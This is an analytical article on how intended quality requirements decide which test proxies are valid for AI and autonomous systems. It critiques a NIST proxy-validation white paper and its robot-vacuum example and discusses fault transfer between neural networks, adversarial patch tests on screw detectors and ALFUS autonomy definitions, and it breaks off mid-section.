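# How intended quality requirements determine valid test proxies for AI systems

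## What a test proxy is and how quality requirements shape it

A test proxy is a system, simulation or task that engineers test in place of the real system in real use, so that they can apply the result to the real one. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Aircraft makers test scale models in wind tunnels, and car makers use dummies in crash tests. With AI, the proxy may be a small robot in place of a large one, a simulated street in place of a real one, or practice tasks in place of the work a program will later do for customers. The *target system* is the AI system that people want to learn about, and its *use conditions* are the environment, tasks, users and permissions under which it will work.

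No test proxy shares every property of the real thing, so testers have to choose which properties to keep, and the right choice depends on the quality being tested. For example, a crash dummy gives good evidence about broken ribs but none about whether the seat is comfortable.

### Why engineers test something else

A critical AI system is one whose failure could do the public substantial harm. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues for testing a harmless equivalent of such a system when a direct test would be dangerous, impossible to arrange, or far too expensive for a scenario that will hardly ever occur. *Proxy Verification and Validation For Critical Autonomous and AI Systems* (Laplante, Kassab and Defranco, 2022) points out that no one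 can test a space system in all its operating modes before launch, or push a nuclear plant into a real temperature overload to see how its software responds.

Sifakis (2023) points out in *Testing System Intelligence* that random testing cannot in practice guarantee a rate below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁸, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 0.05 at λ = 10⁻⁸. This takes about 3/λ hours, or 300 million, which is about 34,000 years for one machine or 34 years for a fleet of a thousand.

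An hour of testing shows less about an AI system than about a conventional one. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change the output a great deal. A thermostat that works at 18 and 22 degrees very probably works at 20, but an image classifier that correctly classifies two photographs may still fail on a third that looks to a person like something in between.

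### Verification, validation and two kinds of validity

Sifakis writes a test as y = C[S](x), where a system S, placed in a context C, receives an input x and produces a behaviour y. A rule P(x, y) then determines whether that behaviour counts as a success. Proxies differ in which of these elements they change. A smaller robot changes S, a simulator changes C, and a set of stand-in tasks changes x. P often changes too, without anyone remarking on it, as when an automatic score replaces a customer's judgement.

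Two older terms from engineering describe what a test is for. In NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, which borrows here from the quality standard ISO 9000, verification checks that a product meets the specification its makers worked from. Validation checks that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and for that the tester has to know the user and the setting. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, draw the same line with a formula from the software theorist Michael Jackson:

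facts about the environment, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side can be proved from the left. Verification shows that the program and its hardware satisfy the specification. Validation shows that the program and hardware, together with the facts about the environment, satisfy the requirement. A delivery robot that brakes within 0.3 seconds of detecting an obstacle may pass verification and still hit people if people on the street step out from behind parked vans. The definitions of these terms for AI are not yet settled. NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026 and asked the public to comment on how it defines verification and validation.

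Validity is also a property of the test itself. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is claimed to measure. NIST's *Outline* gives an example of a test that lacks it, in which an organisation wants to know whether an AI system is secure but tests only the model inside it, leaving out the servers and other infrastructure. The result may be accurate for the model, but it does not measure the security of the whole system. Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare language models, raise the same concern. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, survey 373 studies and conclude that scores can rise while the capability behind them remains uncertain. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether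 a difference in scores is real, let alone what quality it reflects.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) describes a Google model that detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with high accuracy in the laboratory. Its accuracy dropped in Thai hospitals, where about 20% of the images fell short of the quality the developers had assumed. The laboratory test measured a relevant property, but under conditions that didn't match those in the hospitals. The system also disrupted the nurses' work, which the accuracy figure didn't measure. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Some appeared to be met in simulation, until experiments on a physical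 testbed ran into hardware limits.

### Design for X and the testable requirement

Engineers learned long ago that if they want to check a quality at the end, they have to design for it from the beginning. This practice is called *design for X*, where X is the chosen quality, and it developed in manufacturing. In design for assembly, engineers go through a product part by part and ask whether each part needs to be separate, because removing a part also removes the work of fetching, turning and fastening it. In design for testability, chip designers add wiring used only for testing. It links the memory cells inside the chip into a chain, so that a tester can load a known state, let the chip run one step and read out the result. Without such a chain, a fault deep inside the chip may go undetected for a very long time.

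In software, the X in "design for X" is usually a quality from a standard list. Farrell and colleagues start from the nine in ISO/IEC 25010:2023: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. They argue that autonomous systems need several more, including privacy, robustness and transparency. Laplante and colleagues briefly apply design for X to proxies, writing that designing for a quality such as testability or reliability ensures that the system's most important characteristics appear in the proxy's final design. "Ensures" is too strong, because naming reliability in a design document is not enough to determine which features of a street a test yard must reproduce.

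Words like "reliable" and "usable" are not yet requirements anyone can check. Lavazza and Morasca give "the application must be reliable" as an example of an empty requirement, because it neither defines "reliable" nor provides a way to quantify it. Two careful testers could reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong. Making such a requirement checkable starts with choosing a measure and a required level. For "the system should be usable", Maalej and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on the time a user needs for a task, the number of interactions, or a satisfaction score. Where exact figures are premature, they allow ranges. For example, precision (the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct) might have to reach 80 to 89.9% in the first release and above 90% in the second.

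Most requirements that compare an AI system with people are not measurable, though they sound it. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example "detects targets as well as humans", which doesn't specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether it is human performance at its peak or over a whole day. The department also asks that requirements be testable in practice, which means somebody must be able to build and pay for the test programme.

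In Lavazza and Morasca's formula, a requirement holds only under certain conditions, which are facts about the environment. If these change, the requirement can fail even though the software stays the same. Lavazza and Morasca give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because of an inadequate description of the horizontal speeds it could reach. For conventional software, a good expert can in principle write down all these facts, but people build learned systems for problems where this isn't possible. Nobody can list everything that makes a tumour visible on a scan, so developers train a model on recorded examples, which are a small subset of what the world can produce. Any list of conditions for an AI system is therefore provisional, and a proxy based on the list has the same gaps.

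### From goal to shared property: a delivery robot

Deriving a test proxy starts with the goal, which determines a measurable quality requirement. The next steps are to identify the conditions that quality depends on and, from those, the properties the test must share with actual use. NIST's *Outline* covers the first part of this process, in which objectives determine requirements and requirements drive the evaluation.

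A hypothetical robot delivers parcels along a town's pavements. Its goal is to deliver all day without hurting anyone or stalling on a corner, which implies at least two requirements.

| Step | Avoids pedestrians | Battery lasts a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality requirement | Keeps 50 cm away from pedestrians in at least 99.9% of encounters, at up to 6 km/h, by day or under street lamps, in dry weather or rain | Ends an eight-hour shift with at least 10% charge on 95% of working days, between −5 and 35 °C, with up to 10 kg aboard |
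| Conditions on which the quality depends | Cameras and their height, software version, light, rain, how people walk and stop, the robot's speed and stopping distance | Total weight, slopes, number of starts and stops, temperature, age of the battery, power that the computer draws |
| What a test may leave out | The battery, the length of the shift, the contents of the parcel | Pedestrians, colours, street lamps, the cameras themselves if something else draws the same power |

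A test of a quality must share the conditions that the quality depends on. These conditions differ between the two columns, so whether a proxy is good depends on which requirement it is meant to test.

Suppose the maker of a delivery robot builds two test rigs. The first, a yard rig, puts the real cameras and software on a light chassis wrapped in foam, which meets actors and dummies in a fenced yard for ten minutes at a time and takes its power from a cable. It is a serious test of pedestrian avoidance but cannot test the battery, because it has none. The second rig puts a full-weight chassis on rollers in a climate chamber, replays the slopes and stops of a recorded working day, and replaces the cameras and computer with a heater that draws the same current. It is a good battery test, even though it cannot detect pedestrians. The yard rig looks far more like a delivery robot, but this resemblance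 does not make it a better battery test.

Sifakis formalizes this point by putting two test cases in the same class for a property P if both get the same verdict on P. For the battery, a pedestrian in a black coat and one in a yellow coat belong to the same class, so a tester needs at most one of them. For avoidance at dusk, they may belong to different classes, and a test yard where every actor wears a yellow safety vest leaves out the most important case, a pedestrian in dark clothing.

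### When the test is harder or easier than real use

Even a carefully designed proxy will miss some of its conditions. Whether a miss invalidates the result depends on its direction and on the claim the result is meant to support.

To support the claim that a robot is reliable, a test must be at least as hard as real use. The light chassis in the yard stops in a shorter distance than the loaded robot would, so the yard is easier than the street, and a good score there doesn't show that the robot is reliable on the street. The maker can fix this by delaying the brakes enough that the chassis needs as much room to stop as the heaviest robot, or a little more.

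A test meant to show that a system cannot do something must be no harder than real use. Suppose the town allows the robot on the pavement because it cannot climb down and back up a kerb, and so cannot roam the streets. The robot's failure on a test kerb that is higher or more slippery than those in town proves very little. A valid test would use the lowest, roughest kerb in town, a full battery and many attempts. The same requirement applies to claims that an AI model lacks some dangerous ability.

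A test proxy relies on a one-way implication, similar to the one in Sifakis's *replacement test*, where one system can replace another if it succeeds in every case in which the other succeeds. The reverse need not hold. Sifakis compares two systems in a single context, but the same reasoning works for one system in two settings. Let p be the system's success rate in the test and q its success rate in real use. If the test is at least as hard as real use, then p ≤ q, and any lower bound on p is also a lower bound on q. If the test is no harder, then p ≥ q, and any upper bound on p is also an upper bound on q. So when the yard rig, with its brakes delayed, gets through 3,000 representative encounters without a fault, the maker can say with about 95% confidence that p is at least 99.9%, and therefore that q is too. If the yard were easier than the street, the same result would not support any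 figure for the street.

An easy test is still useful when a system fails it. If a robot hits dummies in an easy yard, it will very probably hit people on a harder street, and the maker has learned this with little effort.

The rule can fail in two ways. First, a proxy may be harder in one respect and easier in another, such as a dark yard full of slow walkers, and then neither inequality can be assumed until someone measures how the two effects compare. The second problem is specific to learned systems, for which what looks harder to a person may not be harder for the machine. Sifakis discusses *adversarial examples*, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, which a neural network nevertheless misclassifies. If a model can classify two seemingly identical inputs differently, "at least as hard" is an assumption about that particular model, and the maker has to check it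 by running some of the same cases in the yard and on the street.

### What the test should not share

A proxy must match its target in whatever causes the system to succeed or fail, but a failure on the proxy should do as little harm as possible. A proxy that matched its target in every respect would bring back the danger that made it necessary. For example, a good pedestrian dummy has a person's outline, clothing and gait, because the car's cameras respond to those, but it can't be injured.

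A test proxy can also deliberately change how often events occur. A child may run out from behind a van once in ten thousand real deliveries but fifty times a day in the test yard. This is legitimate as long as the maker then weights the results for each kind of encounter by its share in real use, because the raw success rate from the yard doesn't represent performance on any real street.

Sometimes the same property affects both how safe a proxy is and how accurately it represents the real robot. A test rig should be light to reduce injuries in a collision, but the real robot's weight also affects how soon it can stop. Delaying the brakes on a light rig can reproduce the real robot's stopping distance without adding weight. It is harder to make a rig safe without changing how people behave around it. People step out of the way of a heavy machine but may linger in front of one wrapped in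 foam, so removing the danger changes the behaviour the robot has to predict. In such a case the proxy cannot be both harmless and faithful, and the maker has to estimate the difference from cautious trials with the real robot.

### Properties that testing cannot settle

Even with a well-matched proxy, what testing can establish depends on the type of property. Sifakis distinguishes safety properties (the system never enters a bad state), security properties (it withstands attacks) and performance properties, which concern resources and their use. Battery life is a performance property, and testers can measure it directly. "The robot never hits a pedestrian" is a safety property. Because it applies to every possible run, testers can refute it with one collision but can't prove it, however many runs they complete without one. Proof would require a mathematical model of the whole system, which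 engineers have for flight controllers but, for practical purposes, lack for neural networks.

This is why the robot's requirement specifies 99.9%. Statistics can support a claim about a rate, but not a claim that something never happens. The sample of encounters has to represent real ones, though, and Sifakis doubts that anyone yet knows how to draw such a sample for driving. In his comparison of six cases, tests of a flight controller can yield conclusive evidence and vaccine trials yield statistical evidence. For image classifiers and simulated self-driving cars, he writes "statistical evidence" with a question mark. For ChatGPT's answers in ordinary language, he sees no objective evidence, because nobody can state exactly which answers count as correct. He makes an exception for restricted parts of language with a precise meaning, which leaves room for tasks whose outcome a program can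 check.

He is most pessimistic about testing what he calls human-centric properties. A test can only compare inputs with outputs, so it cannot assess a quality that nobody can define in those terms. He counts belief and intention among such qualities, and considers fairness, transparency and accountability difficult, if not impossible, to specify and test. NIST is less pessimistic, but its *Outline* acknowledges that testing may never fully address some heavily debated questions of ethical behaviour. Maalej and colleagues would break a quality like fairness into parts that engineers can work with, such as fairness between genders or professions.

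Sifakis seems to go too far on fairness. Testers can observe whether the delivery robot keeps as much distance from wheelchair users as from people on foot, so the yard used as a proxy needs wheelchairs. But a wheelchair user may need more room to turn, so the town has to decide whether fairness requires equal distance before anyone can say what the yard should contain.

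## The NIST proxy process and its robot vacuum example

For the delivery robot, someone had to decide which properties of the street each test rig must share. In a September 2024 NIST white paper, Laplante and colleagues propose a general procedure for such decisions and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner as a proxy for a self-driving car. Parts of the procedure are useful, but the example is much weaker because it compares the two machines on nine points and leaves out most of what determines whether a car avoids an obstacle.

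### Three conference papers and a white paper

The idea goes back to three conference papers that Phillip Laplante, Joanna DeFranco and Mohamad Kassab presented in the autumn of 2022. In the earliest, Laplante and colleagues suggested that one system might serve as a proxy for another if the two had similar applications, users, AI algorithms and operational profiles, meaning the mix of tasks and conditions a system meets in use. They already considered the vacuum as a proxy, but only for "some aspects" of an autonomous vehicle. A few weeks later, DeFranco, Kassab and Laplante (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Critical AI System Characteristics*, announced a scheme with five dimensions for describing a critical system and a weighting system for finding equivalent proxies.

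Kassab, Defranco and Laplante (2022) took a different approach in another paper at the same conference, *Investigating Bugs in AI-Infused Systems*. They classified the defects that critical AI systems are likely to have, so that engineers could build a proxy with similar defects. Such a proxy resembles its target in how it fails, which is more useful to a tester than a general resemblance. Suppose a car's vision software tends to lose track of a pedestrian who passes behind a lamp post. Engineers could plant the same flaw in a small robot and see whether their planned tests catch it. If the tests miss the flaw in the robot, they will probably miss it in the car too.

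The white paper, which Rick Kuhn and Jeff Voas of NIST joined as authors, keeps the robot vacuum example and the five dimensions but leaves out the defect classification. It also has no dimension for users, although a passenger asleep in a car is in a very different position from someone watching a robot vacuum.

The paper makes two separate proposals. Most of it is about finding or building a harmless machine on which to run dangerous tests, but the executive summary proposes reusing test material that already exists for a similar system. Both proposals depend on similarity between systems. NIST (2024) announced the paper as a process with a way to measure that similarity, so that testers can "impute" the proxy's results to the critical system. Laplante and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract in NIST's catalogue, where they offer only "a suggestion" about reusing test material and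 write that it would be a significant research advance if it worked.

The white paper by Laplante and colleagues reports no experiment, and its publication record lists no supplementary material or revisions.

### How the process runs

The process has five phases: assess the risk, identify proxies, verify their similarity, write misuse cases, and test those cases.

Laplante and colleagues base their risk assessment on the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defines, such as energy, healthcare and transportation. They suggest that any system in these sectors could count as critical, and that a sector may grade its systems by how much the AI does. In healthcare, an AI system might assist a doctor, augment the doctor's work or act autonomously, and they would treat the autonomous system as critical.

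This is very broad. The sectors include lodging, retail and sports leagues, so a vacuum that cleans a hotel lobby could qualify. They also include agricultural chemicals, so a robot that sprays weed killer arguably qualifies too. The white paper later uses both machines as the non-critical substitutes.

Next, the testers look for a proxy, which should be functionally equivalent to the critical system but safe to test. It need not come from the same field. The testers describe the critical system and each candidate in the same terms and compare the descriptions. They then run ordinary use cases on the machines to check whether they match in practice. If they do, the testers work out what could go wrong with each proxy, rank these misuse cases by risk, and run them.

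Searching for a similar proxy doesn't check fitness for an intended use, although Laplante and colleagues call the search "a kind of validation". A robot vacuum could resemble a car in every listed respect, and we still wouldn't know whether the car is fit to carry passengers.

### What the five dimensions compare

The taxonomy describes a system by its physical environment, its application purpose, its operational characteristics, its algorithms and the techniques its developers used.

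The environment may be natural or built, and may be land, air, space, water or cyberspace. These categories are coarse, since "land" covers both a living-room carpet and a foggy motorway. Laplante and colleagues want the proxy to use the same algorithms as the critical system and to learn in the same way, either from labelled examples (supervised learning) or without labels (unsupervised learning). They also compare development techniques, including programming languages and tools, because testing might reveal side effects of those choices.

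Whether a proxy should match the real system's programming language depends on the requirement being tested. Java programs can pause briefly to reclaim memory, which could delay a car's braking, so the language may be worth matching when the requirement is about reaction time. The language has almost no effect on whether the vision software can recognise a cyclist at dusk. The taxonomy compares languages in both cases because it doesn't link properties to the quality under test.

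That link should be in application purpose, where Laplante and colleagues introduce design for X. Testers study the system's domain (such as reasoning, planning or providing a service) and its AI goals (such as language processing or computer vision) to find the characteristics that the proxy should share. If the critical system is to operate autonomously, the proxy must be the same type of autonomous system. Testers should determine whether that type is fully or semi-autonomous, terms the white paper takes from existing standards.

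The autonomy rule makes sense. Suppose a car drives itself on the motorway but hands control back to its driver at roadworks. Some of its worst accidents may happen while the driver looks up from a phone and tries to understand the situation. A robot vacuum that never hands control to a person cannot reproduce this handover.

However, when Laplante and colleagues fill in their template for a car, they enter "Reasoning, learning, planning, services" under application purpose. None of these is a quality requirement. The white paper relies on design for X, but its template has no place to state what X is. It has no entry for reliability or the required level of it, or for whether the system is fully or semi-autonomous. A tester could therefore match every entry with a machine designed to be cheap, even though the car was designed for safety.

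### Three machines with nearly the same description

The goal in the worked example is to test the obstacle avoidance algorithm in a car's navigation system. Laplante and colleagues label the operational characteristics O1 to O5 and describe the car and two possible proxies as follows.

| Property | Scale | Autonomous vehicle | Robot weed killer | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical environment | In words | Land | Land | Land |
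| Application purpose | In words | Reasoning, learning, planning, services | Reasoning, learning, planning, services | Reasoning, learning, planning, services |
| O1: moving or stationary | 0 = no, 1 = yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O2: mission (navigation, target acquisition, target attack, gathering, delivering) | One digit for each, 1 if it applies | 11111 | 11111 | 11111 |
| O3: financial consequences | 0 (none) to 9 (catastrophic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
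| O4: social consequences | 0 (none) to 9 (catastrophic) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| O5: human risk | 0 (none) to 9 (catastrophic) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | In words | KMP algorithm | KMP algorithm | KMP algorithm |
| Development technique | In words | Java | Java | Java |

The weed killer and the vacuum have identical entries in the table, and the robot lawn mower has none. Yet Laplante and colleagues rank the machines by criticality and functionality, with the vacuum at level 1, the weed killer at level 2, the mower at level 3 and the car at level 4. The ranking is plausible, but it cannot come from the table. Any formula that computes a proxy's similarity to the car from the table entries must give the vacuum and the weed killer the same score, whatever its weights, because the table lacks the information that distinguishes them.

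The car differs from its proxies only in social consequences, where it scores 9 and they score 0. Any tester should want this difference, but Laplante and colleagues call matching the operational characteristics vital for accuracy, and three of those characteristics measure harm. Testers who followed that advice literally would need a proxy as dangerous as the car.

All three machines get the maximum human risk score of 9, which means catastrophic risk to people such as the operator or a passenger. A high score is at least arguable for the weed killer, because it carries poison, but it is hard to defend for the vacuum. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about a million times the kinetic energy of a 3 kg vacuum moving at 30 cm per second. If the 9 were right, the vacuum would arguably meet the white paper's own definition of a critical AI system and would itself need a proxy.

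Other entries are just as odd. The car scores 0 for financial consequences, even though crashes cost money. All five missions apply to every machine, so the vacuum's missions include attacking targets and making deliveries. Laplante and colleagues don't explain the "KMP algorithm" either. The best-known algorithm with those initials, Knuth–Morris–Pratt, finds a word in a text. Roboticists also use the letters for kernelized movement primitives, a way of learning movements from demonstrations, which would fit a robot better. Readers can't tell which is meant, even though matching algorithms is one of the five dimensions.

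An earlier paper, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), gives a more believable picture of the vacuum, which it treats as the simple case. The vacuum is highly autonomous in its own surroundings, but the scope of its autonomy is low because it does little and has no complex interactions with other devices or people. The part of the design that would hold its ethical and legal principles is trivial. The paper also mentions that security experts had compared four premium robot vacuums for security and privacy problems. Laplante and colleagues give privacy as an example of a social consequence, so their social consequence score of 0 for the vacuum is doubtful too.

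For obstacle avoidance, it would be useful to compare the vacuum and the car on speed, weight, sensors, stopping distance and the behaviour of the obstacles. A vacuum at 30 cm per second can stop within a few centimetres, while a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres after the brakes take hold. The vacuum mostly meets stationary obstacles such as chair legs. It may even locate them by bumping into them, so the definition of success also depends on the machine and its surroundings. By the rule for easy and hard tests, the living room is easier than the road. The car's makers would therefore learn almost nothing about the road from a vacuum that cleans the room without trouble, but if the two machines share planning software and the vacuum freezes whenever two obstacles appear at once, they should look for the same flaw in the car.

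Laplante and colleagues present the taxonomy as a starting point for each industry to refine. They acknowledge that the scales are arbitrary and suggest that a scale from 0 to 99 would work as well. The table may only show how to fill in the form. But a finer scale for human risk still wouldn't record how long a car takes to stop.

### Checking a match with a system nobody can fully test

To check the similarities claimed in the table, testers run suitable use cases on the vacuum and compare the results with the weed killer's, then with the car's. They go on to misuse cases only after a successful comparison.

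Laplante and colleagues don't define a successful match. By a simple count, the vacuum matches the car on eight of nine properties, or 89%, but a tester can't know whether this is enough. The white paper contains no weights. For details, it refers readers to the 2022 taxonomy paper, whose abstract mentions a weighting system. Laplante and colleagues suggest that testers could adapt similarity measures from transfer learning, in which developers use a model trained on one dataset in another setting.

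Even with a threshold, the process would be partly circular. Testers have to run the car to confirm that the vacuum is a good proxy for it, but they wanted a proxy because some tests on the car are too dangerous. Many other tests are safe, however. A maker can drive the car slowly around a closed track and compare its behaviour with the vacuum's.

A proxy that behaves like the car in safe cases may still behave differently in dangerous ones. Suppose both machines steer around a cardboard box at walking pace. The maker wants to know what the car does if a child runs out while it is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road, when stopping distance and tyre grip decide the outcome. Neither mattered at walking pace, so the safe comparison could not have revealed a difference in them. Imputing the proxy's results to the car therefore assumes that whatever causes failures in the dangerous cases was already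 operating in the safe ones. Engineers can sometimes defend this assumption, for example when the failure lies in software that runs the same way at any speed. Laplante and colleagues don't discuss when it holds.

In the ranking from vacuum to weed killer to mower to car, each step is smaller than the jump from vacuum to car, but the differences can add up. Suppose all four machines could run the same 1,000 scenarios, and each machine's pass or fail verdict differed from its neighbour's in at most 10% of them. The verdicts for the vacuum and the car could then differ in as many as 30%. The last step, from mower to car, still requires tests on the car.

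Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, deal with a similar problem by testing the similarity measure before they rely on it. They wanted to reuse test sets made for existing neural networks on a new one. To find out whether similar networks have similar faults, they took networks that already had test sets and treated each in turn as new. They ranked the other networks by similarity to it and checked whether test sets from the more similar ones exposed more of its faults. If a measure passes this check often enough, a developer has some reason to use it for a network without a test set.

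Engineers could do the same with robots. They would need a collection of harmless machines that they can test thoroughly, such as vacuums, mowers and weeders. They would predict each machine's failures from those of the machines most similar to it, then test it to check the prediction. If the similarity score didn't predict failures well, they would have no good reason to rely on it for a car. Even if it did, it may not work for a car, which is far heavier and faster than anything in the collection. Tambon and colleagues didn't have this problem, because all the networks in each comparison had learned the same task.

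### Do tests carry over from one model to another?

The results of that study also bear on the white paper's other proposal, the reuse of old test material. Tambon and colleagues used five types of image classifier, which sorted small pictures into ten classes, and five types of language model, which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained each type ten times from different random starting points. They grouped each network's errors into fault types and measured how much a borrowed test set covered:

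coverage = fault types found by both the borrowed and the network's own test set ÷ fault types found by its own test set

A well-chosen borrowed set covered roughly 20% to 45% of the fault types that a purpose-made set would find, so a developer who relied on a single borrowed set would miss more than half of them. Borrowing a set saves time, and a well-chosen one usually did better than one picked at random.

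Tambon and colleagues compared six measures of similarity, and none worked in every case. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. One measure, which compares the networks' internal activity, had a median correlation of 0.55 with fault coverage for the image classifier VGG19. For another classifier, PreResNet20, with test images made in the same way, the correlation was −0.22, so networks that scored as more similar tended to supply less useful tests. Similar accuracy was often a poor guide too.

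A shared design was not a reliable guide either. RoBERTa is a language model from the same family as BERT, and measures that respond to architecture group the two together. But the tests that suited RoBERTa best usually came from XLNet, which has a different architecture. A measure that compares the models' outputs predicted this much better. Some related models did share faults, such as BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it. These networks are small by current standards, and the numbers may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the findings are evidence against the NIST taxonomy, which treats "same algorithm" as a strong sign that two systems fail alike.

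The Danish Technological Institute is developing an industrial robot that refurbishes old laptops, and to replace a screen the robot has to find the screws. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three screw detectors for this robot in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*. All three use the YOLOv11 model, but their developers trained them on different images. The first detector's training images showed only black screws, the second's also included objects that are not screws, and the third's included screw fixtures and a wider range of altered images.

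The researchers searched for small changes that would make a detector fail. Their program laid a soft-edged patch of slightly altered colour over part of an image, near a labelled object, then evolved the patch's position, size and tint over 500 generations to disrupt detection more while altering the image less. They made patches against each detector and tested them on all three detectors, using 25 images that were not in any detector's training data. The table shows the share of altered images on which each detector failed.

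| Training images of the detector the patches were made against | Black-screw detector fails | Detector with non-screws fails | Detector with fixtures fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 42.9% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| Screws and non-screws | 29.8% | 37.3% | 2.4% |
| Extended with fixtures | 18.4% | 8.3% | 15.2% |

A search for patches aimed at the detector trained with fixtures made it fail in 15.2% of cases. If the institute had instead reused existing patches for the black-screw detector, it would have seen failures in only 0.8% of cases and might have concluded that the new detector was nearly immune. The reused patches were too easy a test because they targeted weaknesses the new detector didn't have.

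In the other direction, the patches made against the fixture detector broke the black-screw detector in 18.4% of cases. Part of this is due to the black-screw detector's fragility, since patches from a random search on the fixture detector also broke it in 13.2% of cases. Even so, the asymmetry is a problem for any process that relies on a single similarity score. A score that is the same in both directions cannot reflect that tests carry over well one way and hardly at all the other.

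In a larger set of images, Isaku and colleagues also found that the black-screw detector mostly mislabeled objects, while the fixture detector more often drew its box in the wrong place. A test that checked only labels would have missed the main fault of the fixture detector, which was the more robust model.

These three detectors could have identical entries in the NIST template because they run on the same robot, do the same job and use the same algorithm. They differ only in their training images, and the template has no entry for training data. Laplante and colleagues do acknowledge that confidence in a proxy's results depends on how equivalent its training data are to the critical system's, and that equivalence may be impossible to achieve. The sample is small, with three detectors and 25 images from one company's workshop, but it shows that systems with identical descriptions can fail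 in very different ways.

Reusing inputs is also easier than reusing scenarios. The screw detectors can share inputs because they all accept the same photographs. A car's cameras can't take a vacuum's bumper signals, so a tester can reuse only the scenario, such as "an object appears suddenly ahead", and has to rebuild it at a different size and speed. Even between more similar settings, a substitute's usefulness depends on the robot, the task and the environment, as Duckietown's *Proxy Domains for Evaluation and Learning* also notes.

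### What the weed killer is good for

The misuse cases are the best part of the white paper because Laplante and colleagues start from how a machine fails. They adapt a NIST method for finding the most critical parts of an information system. Testers list what the weed killer depends on (its sensors, GPS and training data), what constrains it (the weather) and what triggers its actions (obstacles and weeds). Then they ask what happens when each component fails, how this affects the rest of the machine, and which components the machine needs most. The right-hand column below, which lists counterparts for a car, is not in the white paper.

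| Failure | What the weed killer may do | What a car might do |
|---|---|---|
| The camera sensor fails | Miss a weed, or spray a vegetable, an animal or a person | Miss a pedestrian, or brake for a shadow |
| An attacker has hacked the learned algorithm | Avoid weeds or run into objects on purpose | Steer towards an obstacle |
| GPS fails | Spray a neighbour, or hit a fence or a garden ornament | Follow the wrong road or lane |

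In ordinary software engineering, a misuse case describes what a hostile user might do. Laplante and colleagues use the term more broadly, and two of their three cases are breakdowns. They grade each case as ranging from low to high, depending on what the robot sprays or breaks. Giving every case the same range defeats the purpose of ranking them, and testers would do better to split each case by what the robot harms. For example, a camera failure that leads the robot to spray a child should be a separate case from one that leads it to spray a cabbage, because only the first justifies much expense.

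The list also shows how to make the proxy safer without making it less informative. If the testers fill the tank with coloured water, the robot's cameras, software and decisions remain the same, and every mistake leaves a stain on a dummy's coat. In the NIST table, human risk would fall from 9 to nearly 0. A score based on matching would also fall because the proxy would be less similar to the car, even though it would reveal errors just as well.

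What the testers can conclude about the car depends on what they measure. Suppose the weed-killing robot and the car use the same software to detect a frozen camera image and order a stop, and run it on the same type of computer. The testers freeze the image several hundred times, and the robot always orders a stop within half a second. It also always halts before it reaches the dummy, but this is weak evidence about the car, because the robot moves at one metre per second and travels at most half a metre during the delay.

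The half-second itself is more useful. At a speed of v metres per second, with a delay of t seconds and braking at a metres per second squared, a vehicle needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels about 7 metres during the delay and another 14 while braking. Its makers can compare this total of 21 metres with the distance within which it must stop. They reuse the delay measured on the robot but recalculate whether the car passes. This works only if the car's computer, which has more sensor data to process, reacts at least as quickly as the robot's. The makers can check this safely by freezing the camera image on a parked car with everything else switched on.

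## What "autonomous" and "robust" mean in different standards

The NIST white paper requires a proxy to be the same type of autonomous system as its target, so a tester has to know what "autonomous" means. The white paper cites two frameworks, one for unmanned robots and one for cars. They classify machines by different criteria, and the one for cars advises against using the word "autonomous."

In everyday speech, a robot vacuum and a car that drives itself on the motorway are both semi-autonomous, because both sometimes need a person's help. The vacuum can go without help all afternoon until its owner comes home, but the car may need it within seconds.

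### ALFUS: three scales for robots without a crew

In 2003 a working group of US government agencies and their contractors began meeting under NIST's sponsorship to agree on how to describe a robot's autonomy, at first for the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme. Their vocabulary, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), starts with the *unmanned system*, a powered physical system that carries out assigned tasks in the physical world with no human operator aboard its principal components. The system need not move, so a sensor left in a field to listen for vehicles counts.

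ALFUS defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach goals assigned by an operator or another system. A system operates autonomously if it receives its mission from an operator who is not aboard, or from another system, and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". This definition is broad enough that a rover that requests guidance from its operator twice an hour can still count as autonomous.

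In the framework, a *fully autonomous* system accomplishes its mission without human intervention, within a defined scope, while adapting to its conditions. A *semi-autonomous* system needs some human interaction but can operate autonomously in between. In the other two modes, teleoperation and remote control, a person directs the machine more or less continuously. A remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot therefore counts as an unmanned system, even though it makes no decisions itself.

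The framework also describes a system on three axes:

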